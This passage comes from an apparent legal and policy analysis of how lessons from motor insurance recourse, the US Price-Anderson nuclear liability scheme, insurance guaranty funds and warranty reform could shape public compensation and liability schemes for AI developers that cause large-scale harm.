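German law limits what a motor insurer can reclaim, while British law does not. Under section 117 of the German Insurance Contract Act, an insurer that could refuse to pay its own customer remains liable to the victim, up to the minimum cover required by law. As between the two, the customer bears the loss, but the regulation on compulsory motor insurance limits how much the insurer can recover. For breaches before the accident, such as driving drunk or without a licence, the limit is €5,000 from each person responsible. For breaches after the accident, such as leaving the scene, it is normally €2,500, rising to €5,000 for serious deliberate breaches. The limits do not apply to a thief who causes an accident in a stolen car.

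Germany's €5,000 cap makes little difference to deterrence for many drivers. A drunk driver with €3,000 in savings who causes €1m of harm can lose no more than €3,000 under either system, apart from any future wages a creditor can take. A driver who causes the same harm but owns a €400,000 house can lose the house in Britain but only €5,000 in Germany. The cap reduces the penalty most for drivers who could afford to pay. Criminal law, the loss of a licence and higher premiums still apply to all drivers in Germany.

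An AI developer is in a similar position to the homeowner. In the $60bn example, capping recourse at $1bn would cut the developer's expected penalty for skipping the safeguard from $400m a year to $10m. If the safeguard cost more than $10m a year, the developer would save money by dropping it, even though it prevents $300m of expected harm. The cap would have to be at least $30bn for the expected penalty to be as large as that harm.

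A cap could still strengthen deterrence. If the developer expected the state to settle its $40bn claim for $5bn, the yearly penalty would be only $50m. If the claim were capped at $10bn and the state were certain to collect that amount, the penalty would be $100m. Whether a cap strengthens or weakens deterrence depends on how much the state would collect without one, so a legislature that sets a cap should also remove officials' power to settle for less than the cap.

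### What insurers recover, and what insurance does to driving

How much British motor insurers recover overall is unclear, but the cases suggest why the sums may be small. A driver who causes catastrophic injuries usually owes far more than he can pay. In Wilkinson, Evans and the case of the Italian motorcyclist, the insurers sought recovery from people to whom they also owed compensation, so they could keep that money instead of having to find a debtor with assets. The EU rulings have largely closed off that method. Against other drivers, recourse may work more as a threat than as a source of income.

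Evidence on whether compulsory insurance makes drivers less careful comes mainly from the United States. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory. They found that the new laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, and that road deaths rose as more drivers became insured. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, raised deaths by about 6%, though an earlier RAND study by David Loughran (2001) had found no such effect.

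Their result for compulsory insurance is a warning about moral hazard, but it does not show that paying victims after a breach is dangerous, because a driver who buys a policy loses less in an accident whether or not he has broken its terms, and the study did not compare states with strong and weak recourse. Sarit Weisburd's *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (2015) looked more directly at the driver's own share of the cost. Some Israeli employers paid for insurance that spared their workers part of the bill after an accident, and those workers had more accidents as a result. The amounts were modest, which suggests that even a capped recourse claim could affect how people drive, as long as they expect to pay it.

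### Skipped software updates

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, insurers must also pay victims first and may then recover from the policyholder when the policyholder's breach resembles a breach of an AI safety condition. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself in Great Britain, the Act makes the insurer liable to the injured, who do not need to prove that a driver was careless.

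A policy may prohibit changes to the vehicle's software. Owners must install updates that they know, or ought reasonably to know, are safety-critical. The Act defines an update as safety-critical if it would be unsafe to use the vehicle without it. If an accident results directly from a prohibited change or a missing update, the insurer still pays a victim who is not insured under the policy. It can then recover the money from the insured person at fault, to the extent that the policy allows. It may refuse to pay for that insured person's own injuries.

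The Act also gives the insurer a claim against anyone else who is liable for the accident, such as the manufacturer. The injured person deals only with the insurer, which can then pursue an owner who ignored an update or a company that wrote faulty software. An AI backstop could work the same way when a developer and its business customer blame each other. The state would pay the victims, then recover from the developer if it released a model without the required safeguards, or from the customer if it removed them.

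Recourse is narrower here than in the $60bn example, because the accident must be a direct result of the missing update, whereas in that example any loss during a breach led to recourse. Reforms to general insurance law since 1977 have introduced much the same limit. For automated cars, investigators can often test whether the missing update caused the accident by running the old and new software on a recording of it. That may be harder for an AI system with many users and no complete record of what it did.

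### A few very large policyholders

Motor insurers can afford to pay victims first because they spread losses over many customers. If an insurer with a million policies pays a victim £2m and recovers nothing from the driver, the loss is £2 a policy. Public AI reinsurance might cover five developers. If one caused a disaster and the state could not recover $20bn of what it paid out, the other four would have to pay $5bn each, or taxpayers would have to cover the loss. Premiums from careful developers may not be enough, so the state needs money or borrowing power in place before it promises to pay first.

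In another respect the model suits AI companies better than motorists. The largest technology companies could repay most of what the state paid out, so the threat of recourse could influence their decisions. A recourse claim against a startup with few assets that creditors can reach may be worth little more than one against Dylan Shuker.

Drivers also have non-financial reasons to be careful, since they can die in their own accidents, go to prison or lose their licences. An executive who approves the release of an untested model is unlikely to be hurt when it fails, and may have left the company by then. Deterrence would therefore have to rely more on recourse in AI than it does on the roads.

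Finally, the police usually attend a serious road accident, and they can examine the brakes, test the driver's breath and look up the licence within hours. An insurer deciding whether to claim against its customer starts with that evidence. A state seeking $40bn from a developer would need its own investigators, with a legal right to enter the company and preserve its records before anyone could alter them.

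## From 1957: nuclear law pays victims and punishes operators separately

American nuclear law makes little use of recourse, unlike motor insurance law. Private insurance and an industry pool pay the victims of an accident, while regulators punish breaches of safety rules separately, with fines, suspended licences and sometimes criminal charges.

The system dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress had opened nuclear technology to private companies in 1954, but they were slow to enter the business because nobody knew what an accident might cost them. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study prepared for a group of energy contractors, describes the Act's aims as guaranteeing money for victims and capping what the industry could owe. Private insurers covered the first part of a loss, and the government promised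 up to $500m on top.

### The layers today

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the current figures. Each nuclear plant site must carry $500m of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 large commercial reactors share the excess equally, up to $158m for each reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise that limit to $165.9m, so the insurance and the owners' payments together provide about $16.3bn for one accident. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

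The owners' shares are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them only after an accident. Congress introduced them in *Public Law 94-197* (1975), which began to phase out the government's layer. The premium was originally between $2m and $5m a reactor.

For large reactors, an industry pool has replaced public money. Trout and colleagues write that the government backs the rest, but the Act commits no particular sum. The operator owes nothing above the limit, and Congress has promised only to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary. The President must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that the damage may exceed the limit. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American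 accident would be $47.8bn, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest. A public AI scheme with the same gap would leave victims dependent on a vote taken after the disaster.

The pool also fills slowly because no owner has to pay more than $24.7m a year for each reactor. The premiums therefore bring in at most about $2.3bn a year and would take more than six years to collect in full. If victims need the money sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, must ask Congress for it or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury. Later premiums repay the advance with interest.

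The operator that caused the accident pays the same premium per reactor as careful operators, so the premium does not punish a breach. But it gives each owner a reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants. Trout and colleagues want AI developers to consider forming their own mutual insurer, which would similarly give each developer a reason to worry about the others' safety.

Reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate. The NRC's authority to cover new plants lapsed from December 2003 to August 2005, but existing plants stayed in the scheme. A state that stopped insuring an AI developer's new models could likewise keep covering the ones already in use, an arrangement known as run-off cover.

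### When an owner does not pay its share

A pool like this works only if its members can pay. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, each owner must show the NRC every year that it could pay its premium. It can do so with a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or certified accounts that show enough cash.

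Each owner must also sign an agreement under which the NRC pays any premium the owner leaves unpaid and the owner reimburses the NRC. Once the NRC has paid, the United States has a lien, or secured claim, on all the owner's property. If the NRC finds that the owner can afford to repay, and the owner does not do so within 120 days of being told, the NRC moves to suspend the owner's operating licence for 30 days. After that, the NRC can terminate the licence.

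This is payment with recourse, although the default is an unpaid bill, not a safety breach. An AI scheme could borrow the lien. In the $60bn example, the state's $40bn claim on the developer would compete with the claims of banks, suppliers and customers, and a lien agreed in advance would put the state ahead of those without security. But the state still could not recover more than the developer's assets are worth. The licence threat applies only to an owner that the NRC considers able to pay, and the Act as it now stands (U.S. Code, *Indemnification and limitation of liability*) lets the NRC postpone part of the premium if paying it would cause undue hardship to the owner of several plants or to its electricity customers.

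Company structure raises the same difficulty. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines it in the insurance of nuclear plants owned by limited liability companies. The parent of such a company is not normally liable for its debts. An AI developer could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, so the state would need a guarantee from the parent before selling the cover.

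### When victims do not have to prove fault

Price-Anderson leaves victims to sue under the ordinary negligence law of the state where the accident happened, so they may have to prove that the operator was careless. *Public Law 89-645* (1966) allowed regulators to make operators and their insurers give up certain defences in advance, through waivers in the insurance policies and indemnity agreements.

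The waiver takes effect after what the Act calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The operator then cannot argue that it was not at fault or that the claimant's own conduct contributed to the injury. It also cannot claim governmental immunity, or invoke a time limit if the claimant sues within three years of being able to discover the injury and its cause. Claimants still have to prove their losses and that the accident caused them.

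This makes the operator's compliance irrelevant to the victims' claim. Someone injured by a plant with falsified inspection records has the same case as someone injured by a plant that followed every rule, and neither has to obtain the plant's internal documents. The same rule would greatly help people harmed by an AI system whose developer holds all the evidence.

But the waiver applies only to the operator's defences against the victim, not to claims that fall outside the insurance policy. Unlike British motor law, it therefore does not stop an insurer from relying on its customer's breach. The NRC deals with that risk by controlling the policies. It must approve each owner's proof of cover, and it publishes a model policy with exclusions for matters such as war, weapons work and damage to the plant itself. None of the exclusions depends on whether the operator obeyed safety rules. The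 model policy also insures anyone else who is legally responsible for the damage, such as a supplier, so victims can claim without first working out whose mistake caused it.

A gap in the private policy could still carry over into the layer above, because ANI, the insurer that provides this cover, describes its second-layer policy as "following form", meaning it adopts the terms of the policy below. A state that reinsures AI risks would therefore have good reason to approve the wording of the private policies beneath its own.

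### Three Mile Island

The only serious test of the scheme came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The governor advised some people within five miles to leave. According to an Insurance Information Institute account reproduced in ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, insurance adjusters immediately advanced living expenses to families who had left and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The Act now provides that such emergency payments do not count as an admission of liability, and that victims need not sign away their claims to receive them.

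Residents also brought a class action, which led to a $20m fund in 1981 for more than 15,000 claims from people and businesses within 25 miles. Insurers paid a total of about $71m, including legal costs. This was well within the first layer of cover, which was $140m at the time, and no accident has reached the second layer. The operator collected $300m from a separate group of insurers for damage to its own plant, more than four times what was spent on its neighbours' claims.

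The waiver never took effect. The NRC can call an accident extraordinary only if it meets two tests. The accident must release a substantial amount of radiation beyond the site, for example enough to give someone off-site a whole-body dose of more than 20 rem. It must also cause substantial damage, which can mean five deaths or hospital admissions within 30 days, or $5m of losses.

In its *Determination* (1980), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that Three Mile Island did not meet the radiation test. The highest dose anyone actually received was probably about 75 millirem, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold. NRC staff also calculated the dose for a hypothetical person who constantly moved to the most radioactive spot outside the plant, and that was also below the threshold. The NRC made no finding on damage. Payments eventually came to about 14 times the $5m in the damage test,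 and most of the money went on evacuation costs.

The decision took more than a year, although the NRC itself said the tests were objective so that they could be applied soon after an accident. In 1985 it proposed reducing the whole-body threshold to 5 rem, but its staff abandoned the idea 15 years later. Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, argued that Congress had meant the waiver only for exceptional events. Public Citizen, the campaign group that had asked for the change, protested on behalf of residents with cancer in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*. The waiver would have spared those residents from proving negligence, but they would still have had to prove that radiation caused their illness, which is probably harder at such low doses.

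Travers had a point about what Congress intended in 1966, but Congress had pictured a sudden, large release of radiation. The people around Three Mile Island lost money because they had to leave home. An AI statute could have the same flaw if it eased victims' claims only after deaths or physical destruction. If a dangerous model escaped its developer's control, hospitals might shut down their systems for weeks as a precaution and lose a great deal without anyone being hurt. It would be simpler to remove the fault defences in every claim on the public cover, or to use a trigger based on total losses.

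### Fines for government contractors

The Energy Department hires contractors to run its nuclear facilities, and here the government itself carries the risk. It indemnifies the contractors for up to $16.6bn per accident, even if the accident results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and does not reclaim the money afterwards.

Before it renewed the Act in 1988, Congress considered refusing indemnity for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, or allowing recourse against the contractor. It rejected both and instead gave the department power to fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal charges. Brown writes that the House tried again to make contractors answer for serious misconduct during the renewal that ended in 2005, but the final law left the provision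 out.

Contractors had warned that they would stop working for the Department of Energy without full protection. In Brown's account, the department would then have had to rely on federal employees or on less competent firms with too few assets to pay for an accident. The department similarly argued in its 1998 report to Congress that an exception for gross negligence raised serious questions about hiring contractors and compensating victims promptly. The need for prompt compensation is a good reason not to deny cover, but it is not an objection to recourse.

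The case against recourse therefore depends on the fear that contractors would leave. That fear is reasonable when the government hires a company to do dangerous work on its behalf. But AI developers mostly sell their own products for profit, and a developer that gave up public cover would face the whole liability itself. The contractors' argument would be stronger for a developer doing defence work that the government could not easily get elsewhere.

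The department also explained in 1998 why it did not make contractors buy insurance. Private insurers offered at most $200m of cover per facility, about 2% of the $9.43bn indemnity at the time. Premiums for the roughly 60 main contractors would have cost $30m to $120m a year. The department would have had to reimburse these premiums, so paying them would have given contractors little reason to be careful.

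### Whether the fines are large enough

The 1988 law allowed fines of up to $100,000 per violation for each day it continued, which inflation adjustments had raised to $110,000 by 1998. At that rate, a violation lasting a year would cost a contractor about $40m, less than half of 1% of the indemnity. Initially, seven named organisations were exempt, and the Department of Energy automatically cancelled fines on nonprofit educational institutions. Congress ended both exemptions in 2005, according to the department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), but it limited a nonprofit's fines to the fees it earned in that contract year.

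It is unclear how much contractors have paid in fines in total, or how the fines have affected safety. In 1998 the department called the fines a valuable tool, but it was judging its own programme. Brown cites the small number of claims as proof that the system works. That doesn't show that the fines helped, because the government had paid only about $1.5m in claims over the three decades before they existed. A later settlement of about $78m over Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, came from a lawsuit that began in 1985, also before the fines.

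Critics of Price-Anderson argue that it protects the industry from the full cost of the worst accidents, and a $40m fine does little to change that. But the fine shouldn't be measured against the indemnity, because a contractor pays the fine for breaking a rule and would face a recourse claim only if a disaster followed the breach, which may be very unlikely in any one year.

In the $60bn example, skipping the safeguard adds $300m a year to the expected harm. A fine of about $820,000 a day would make the developer bear that cost if the regulator caught every breach. If it caught only half, the fine would have to be about $1.64m a day. A small developer with $5bn in assets could pay $300m a year, but its expected recourse penalty would be only $50m. Officials may also be more willing to collect $300m from a company that will survive the payment than to bankrupt it with a $40bn claim.

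The Energy Department's maximum would be far too low for such a developer, which would save money by dropping any safeguard that cost more than $40m a year. Unlike an AI regulator, the department can also inspect its own sites and, because its contracts typically last no more than five years, replace a contractor that keeps breaking the rules. An AI regulator would have to find breaches inside a private company before an accident drew attention to them.

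## From 1969: guaranty funds pay when the insurer fails

A law that makes the insurer pay first, as British motor law does, doesn't protect victims if the insurer is bankrupt, because their claim is then on a company with no money. An AI disaster could easily bankrupt an insurer, because one faulty system might produce claims on many policies at the same time.

Public reinsurance would not necessarily fill the gap. When an American insurer fails, the liquidator collects what its reinsurers owe and adds it to the insurer's other assets (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues 2025, *Insurance Guaranty Funds*). Suppose a state owes a failed insurer $20bn for an AI disaster. The insurer has no other assets, and owes $20bn to the victims and $5bn to its other policyholders. If everyone ranks equally, the victims receive only $16bn, and the other policyholders receive $4bn that the state paid because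 of the disaster. The creditors of the Harrington Motor Company gained in the same way a century ago. This is another reason to give victims a direct claim on the state.

American states use guaranty funds, financed by the insurance industry, to pay claims when an insurer fails. New York set one up in 1947. Most other states created theirs to head off a federal fund. According to the Cato Institute's *Should Feds Regulate Insurance Company Solvency*, the state regulators' association, the NAIC, adopted a model law in 1969 after the Senate received a bill for a federal fund. Bohn and Hall (1999) write in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* that about three-quarters of the states had copied the model closely by the early 1970s. Every state now has a fund.

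### How a fund takes over

An insurer has to join the fund to get a licence. The fund owes nothing until a court orders the insurer's liquidation. Before that, regulators supervise the troubled company, and may then ask a court to put it into rehabilitation, in which it keeps operating under their control while they try to rescue it.

The funds' national association, the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF), publishes its own version of the model law. Under NCIGF (2024), the liquidation order must include a finding of insolvency and be final, meaning that no court has suspended it. The fund then takes on the failed insurer's duties, up to certain limits, and its rights, including the right to recover money from anyone else responsible for the loss.

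The fund can also use the failed insurer's defences, because it pays only claims within the policy's coverage. If an AI developer's breach allowed its insurer to refuse to pay victims, the fund could usually refuse too. Guaranty funds therefore protect victims from an insurer's insolvency but generally do not protect them from a developer's breach.

Guaranty funds do not cover some kinds of insurance. The NCIGF model excludes marine insurance, so it would not help the creditors of a failed shipping club, and it excludes any insurance that a government provides or guarantees. Abramson and colleagues add that the funds do not protect customers of "non-admitted" insurers, which have no licence from the state and typically take on risks that licensed insurers avoid. Advanced AI is the sort of unfamiliar risk that these insurers could end up covering. A state that required AI developers to buy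 private insurance would need to check whether any guaranty fund covered it.

### One claim through the caps

Suppose a small delivery company has a liability policy with a $5m limit. One of its vans hits a pedestrian named Moreno, who wins $2m in damages. The insurer goes into liquidation before it pays.

Under the NCIGF model, the fund pays her $300,000. Everything arising from one person's injury counts as a single claim, so a claim by her husband would fall under the same cap. The fund does not pay interest or punitive damages. Only employees' claims under workers' compensation insurance are exempt from the cap.

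The result depends heavily on where she lives, as the limits in NCIGF's *Claims Parameters* (2025) show.

| Fund | Pays Moreno | Leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | $100,000 | $1.9m |
| NCIGF model | $300,000 | $1.7m |
| NAIC model | $500,000 | $1.5m |
| New York | $1m | $1m |
| Michigan | $2m | $0 |

She can claim the rest from the delivery company and from what remains of the insurer. Suppose the company is bankrupt too, and the liquidator pays 30 cents on the dollar. Under the NCIGF model, she would receive another $510,000 and still be $1.19m short, although the company had bought more than twice the cover she needed. That payment might take a decade or more, as liquidations commonly do.

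These limits work fairly well for car accidents and house fires. Bohn and Hall note that most claims are too small to reach the cap. But the NCIGF model also limits the state funds' combined payments on behalf of one policyholder to $10m for each failed insurer, again excluding workers' compensation. If 1,000 people each had a $2m claim against one AI developer, they would receive an average of $10,000.

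Cybersecurity policies have a much lower limit, with a fund paying at most $300,000 per event, however many people have claims. If an AI system caused a cyberattack with 1,000 victims, all in the same state, they would share $300,000, or $300 each.

### Policyholders who can afford to pay

The model law also excludes wealthy policyholders, on the assumption that they can look after themselves. A company with a net worth above $10m cannot claim for its own losses. States can go further and exclude injured people's claims against a policyholder worth more than $25m. About ten states have such a rule, with thresholds of $25m or $50m.

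The second exclusion no longer applies if the policyholder goes bankrupt, which makes it less harsh. A solvent company therefore pays its victims itself and bears the consequences of choosing a weak insurer, while the fund pays, up to its cap, when the company cannot.

The fund accepts no claim filed more than 25 months after the liquidation order, and the court sometimes sets an earlier deadline. A large AI developer could spend longer than that contesting a case before it went bankrupt, so its victims would have to file with the fund while still ineligible for payment.

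Other states let the fund pay first. Under one provision that NCIGF records, the fund can pay the victims of a policyholder worth more than $25m and then recover the full amount from the policyholder. This payment with recourse is better for victims because they don't have to find out how rich the company is. It also costs the fund little, since the rule applies to companies that can probably repay.

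### Who bears the cost

The fund's payments come partly from the failed insurer's remaining assets. Bohn and Hall report that liquidators hand over an average of only 37 cents for each dollar of assets an insurer had before it failed. The fund raises most of the difference through post-event assessments, which are levies on the surviving insurers. Each insurer pays in proportion to the premiums it collects in the state, regardless of how risky it is.

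Most states limit these levies to 1% or 2% of an insurer's premiums a year. If the insurers in one branch of the market collect $10bn a year, a 2% levy raises $200m. A failure that left $1bn to pay would take five years to finance unless the fund borrowed. Under the NCIGF model, a fund that runs short pays every claimant a proportion of what it owes them, and the rest when money arrives. In nuclear law, the yearly limit on reactor owners' premiums also delays payment.

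An insurer that does not pay its levy can lose its licence or face a fine of up to 5% of the unpaid amount each month. But the fund can postpone the levy for a member that would otherwise fall below its minimum capital, as long as the member pays no dividends in the meantime.

The surviving insurers can often pass on the cost. NCIGF's *Assessment Information* (2025) lists the methods that each state allows. California insurers add a surcharge to their customers' bills, while Colorado insurers include the levy in their prices. Alabama lets insurers deduct 20% of the levy from their state taxes in each of the next five years, so taxpayers eventually cover all of it. Recovering the money through prices is harder in practice, because regulators may be slow to approve an increase and customers may buy less cover.

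New York collects in advance. Insurers pay whenever the fund's balance falls below $150m, with no yearly limit.

### Whether the funds made insurers reckless

Once a guaranty fund promises to pay claims, customers have less reason to avoid an insurer that looks shaky and can choose the lowest price. An insurer close to collapse can then sell policies cheaply, use the premiums to stay in business and leave the claims for later. In effect, it borrows from its customers without paying extra for the risk that it won't repay them. Bank deposit insurance creates the same incentive.

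This is easier to test for insurers than for banks, because the states adopted their funds at different times. In *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996) compared insurers' investments before and after each law adopted between 1969 and 1982. Insurers held riskier assets afterwards, but the increase was statistically significant only for companies owned by shareholders. This fits the theory, since shareholders keep the gains from a risky investment, while policyholders own a mutual insurer.

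*The Risk-Shifting Behavior of Insurers under Different Guarantee Schemes* (Dong, Gründl and Schlütter, 2013) summarises a later study by Downs and Sommer (1999), which also found that the funds led shareholder-owned insurers to take more risk. Insurers with little capital were more likely to do so. Lee and Smith studied what insurers set aside for future claims. Reported losses fell relative to premiums after states adopted funds, most clearly in insurance that covers businesses against several kinds of loss at once. The cost of the levies could not fully explain the fall, which suggests that insurers were understating what they would owe.

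Bohn and Hall matched 135 property and casualty insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995 with 540 solvent ones of similar size. More than 35% of the failed companies had increased their premiums by over 50%, after inflation, in the two years before failure. Less than half that share of the solvent companies had grown as fast.

The 47 fast-growing insurers that failed had also shifted toward lines in which claims take years to settle. These lines rose from 31% to 70% of their business, while the share barely changed at the slower-growing insurers that failed. A company that needs time would choose such lines. Most of the growth came from individuals' liability insurance, mainly for cars, perhaps because business customers, whose larger claims might exceed the caps, choose insurers more carefully.

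Bohn and Hall say their study does not formally test cause and effect. A failing insurer might sell cheap policies whether or not a fund existed, and they had no comparable group of insurers without a fund. They also found that fast growth was less common among failed insurers in states that spent more on regulation per company, so supervision may limit the problem.

Two studies of life insurers also found signs of moral hazard. Grace, Kamiya and colleagues, in *Market Discipline and Guaranty Funds in Life Insurance*, found that customers became somewhat less sensitive to life insurers' financial strength after 16 states created funds, especially when ratings were low. Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan (1996), in *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem*, found that life insurers took less overall risk in states where taxpayers did not pay for failures. Those insurers held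 more risky assets but also more capital to absorb losses. The result suggests that insurers monitor their competitors more closely when they cannot pass the cost of failures on to taxpayers.

Other studies reached less gloomy conclusions. *Market discipline and government guarantees* (Deng, Leverty and colleagues, 2025) compared insurance that state funds protect with insurance they do not. The guarantees made little difference overall, except at insurers that lost an A− rating from A.M. Best, which assesses insurers' finances. After such a downgrade, unprotected business grew more slowly than protected business, by as much as 14.9% for commercial insurers. In China, which collects the levies before any failure, *Guaranty Funds, Government Shareholding and Risk Taking* (Hong and Bao, 2015) found that insurers' risk fell after the funds began.

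Together, the studies suggest that a guarantee does the most harm when a company is already weak and its customers would otherwise have left. That is a reason to limit protection for people who choose the company, but not for bystanders, who never chose it and so could not discipline it by leaving. An AI fund could pay a bystander like Moreno in full and cap payments to the businesses that bought the system.

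### How surviving insurers respond

The levies also affect careful companies. Abramson and colleagues studied 48 failures of American home insurers between 2000 and 2016. They compared each surviving insurer's behaviour in states where the failed company had operated, and where a levy was therefore coming, with its behaviour elsewhere. Survivors cut their premiums in the exposed states by 6.5% a year relative to other states while the failing company was in distress, and by 10.5% a year after its liquidation. They were also more likely to leave the exposed states altogether.

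Insurers had good reasons to sell less. An insurer's share of the levy depends on its market share just before the failure, so selling less then reduces its bill. Selling less after the failure lowers the 2% limit and spreads the payments over more years. Natural disasters do not explain the whole effect, because surviving insurers also cut back after failures with other causes, such as accounting errors. In New York, where insurers pay in advance, the effect was too small to be statistically significant. New York is only one state, but the cuts were also more than twice as large in states without the tax deduction, which supports the view that the levies caused them.

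A guaranty fund can therefore drive away careful companies when it most needs their money. This is a reason for an AI fund to collect at least part of its money before a disaster and to base each developer's share on figures from an earlier year.

### Making other AI developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes applying the guaranty fund idea to AI developers. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania and a former research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers know more about the risks than a regulator can, and that sharing one another's losses would lead them to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards.

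In the earlier $60bn example, the safeguard prevents $300m of expected harm a year but saves an uninsured developer with $40bn in assets only $200m. Under Friedman's rule, the other developers would owe the remaining $20bn, so the safeguard would save them $100m a year and the industry as a whole the full $300m.

But the developer deciding whether to keep the safeguard still faces only $200m. The other $100m affects its decision only if competitors can find out that it has dropped the safeguard and persuade it to change its mind. Competitors have little access to one another's systems, and agreements between them can break competition law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful but suggests an explicit exemption in the statute.

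The scheme also avoids the problem of breach. The other developers pay when a court has found one developer liable and that developer cannot pay. Nothing in the proposal lets them refuse because the liable developer broke a safety condition. Friedman concedes that the proposal depends on courts finding developers liable. If courts rarely did, the other developers would face little risk of having to pay.

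### Dividing the bill by riskiness

Friedman would make each developer's share depend on its riskiness, instead of copying the flat levies that American insurers pay. A formula would estimate that riskiness from figures such as the computing power the developer uses, the number of parameters in its models (the values set in training) and its revenue from AI. A safer developer would owe less when another failed, which would give it a further reason to be careful.

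Those figures measure a developer's size more than its care, however, so one that added an expensive safeguard would owe the same share as before. Friedman criticises ordinary regulation because a rule based on parameter counts can become outdated when smaller models become dangerous, and his formula could become outdated for the same reason. Results from outside safety tests would be a better basis for setting shares, if the tests were hard to game.

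Risk-based charges may also need to exceed the fund's expected cost to deter risk-taking. Dong and colleagues modelled an insurer that decides how much to invest in risky assets. Under a flat charge, it always did best by investing everything in them. A charge that matched the fund's expected cost might not stop this either, because the insurer could still gain at its policyholders' expense. Only a substantially higher charge deterred it. Their model covers a single insurer over one period, so it offers little guidance on how much higher the charge should be for an AI developer.

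### Whether the developer must go bankrupt first

State guaranty funds pay only after an insurer has failed. Friedman calls the equivalent rule for AI an exhaustion threshold, under which the other developers pay nothing until the responsible one can pay no more. He thinks this is probably the cleanest way to limit moral hazard, since the developer loses everything it has before anyone else contributes.

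Even so, Friedman might give it up in some cases. A developer might be close to a major safety breakthrough, or unusually able to reduce risks across the industry. If it collapsed, its staff and technology could pass to less scrupulous companies or to foreign rivals. He therefore suggests alternatives, including a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, a decision by a public authority, or exhaustion with exceptions.

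If the other developers had to pay everything above $25bn, the responsible developer would keep $15bn of its assets, and the safeguard would save it $125m a year instead of $200m. Friedman proposes treating the other developers' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay over time, and denying it government grants and some legal protections. This would be payment with recourse, with competitors as the creditors. Competitors would probably be less willing than officials to forgive the debt, but they might use it to control a rival.

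Deciding which exceptions to allow is harder. Any developer facing bankruptcy could claim to be on the verge of a safety breakthrough, and few outsiders could check. A rule the legislature sets in advance, such as a fixed sum, would leave less room for that argument than a decision made during a crisis.

### Too few firms in the pool

A state's guaranty fund can collect from every licensed insurer in the state, and most failures are small compared with the whole market. A pool of AI developers might have only five members. Suppose one of them, with $40bn, caused a $600bn loss, and the formula divided the remaining $560bn between the other four in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. They would owe $224bn, $168bn, $112bn and $56bn. If the last two were startups with $40bn each, they would go bankrupt too, despite having done nothing wrong, and the other two developers or the victims would have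 to bear another $88bn.

The members are also likely to get into trouble at the same time. A disaster with one AI system could frighten customers and investors away from all of them, or reveal a fault that their systems share. A yearly limit like the insurers' 2% would protect the surviving members but delay payment. If the other four had combined AI revenue of $200bn, the fund could collect at most $4bn a year, so even the $20bn shortfall in the smaller example would take five years to cover.

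Friedman notes that his scheme could sit above private insurance, with the other developers paying only once that insurance had run out. It could also sit below public reinsurance, with the other developers paying up to a fixed amount that they could survive, much as reactor owners do, and the state paying the rest. The state could also advance the developers' share so that victims would not have to wait for the developers to pay.

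## From 1977: reforms require a link between the breach and the loss

A guaranty fund can usually refuse a claim that the failed insurer could have refused, so victims' compensation still depends on which breaches release an insurer. Under the old English rule, breach of any warranty released the insurer, even if the breach had no bearing on the loss. A warranty is a policyholder's promise that something is true or that it will do something.

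In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), the insurance on a ship bound for Africa contained a warranty that she had sailed from Liverpool with at least 50 hands. She left with 46 and took on six more in Anglesey a few hours later. An enemy captured her months afterwards. The insurer owed nothing, even though the brief shortage of men had nothing to do with the capture.

An insurer's liability used to end on the day of the breach, and fixing the breach before the loss did not restore it. Under that rule, an AI developer that switched off a required safeguard for one afternoon in March would have no cover for an unrelated disaster in October. Robert Merkin, in *Insurance Law Reform in New Zealand*, traces the rule to the wars of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Parliament wrote it into the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and it applied to every kind of insurance.

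### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand abandoned the rule in 1977. Insurers often exclude losses that happen in circumstances they consider risky, such as driving an unroadworthy car. Under section 11 of the *Insurance Law Reform Act 1977*, policyholders still recover if they prove, on the balance of probability, that those circumstances did not cause or contribute to the loss. For example, the insurer would pay if a tree fell on a parked car with worn brakes.

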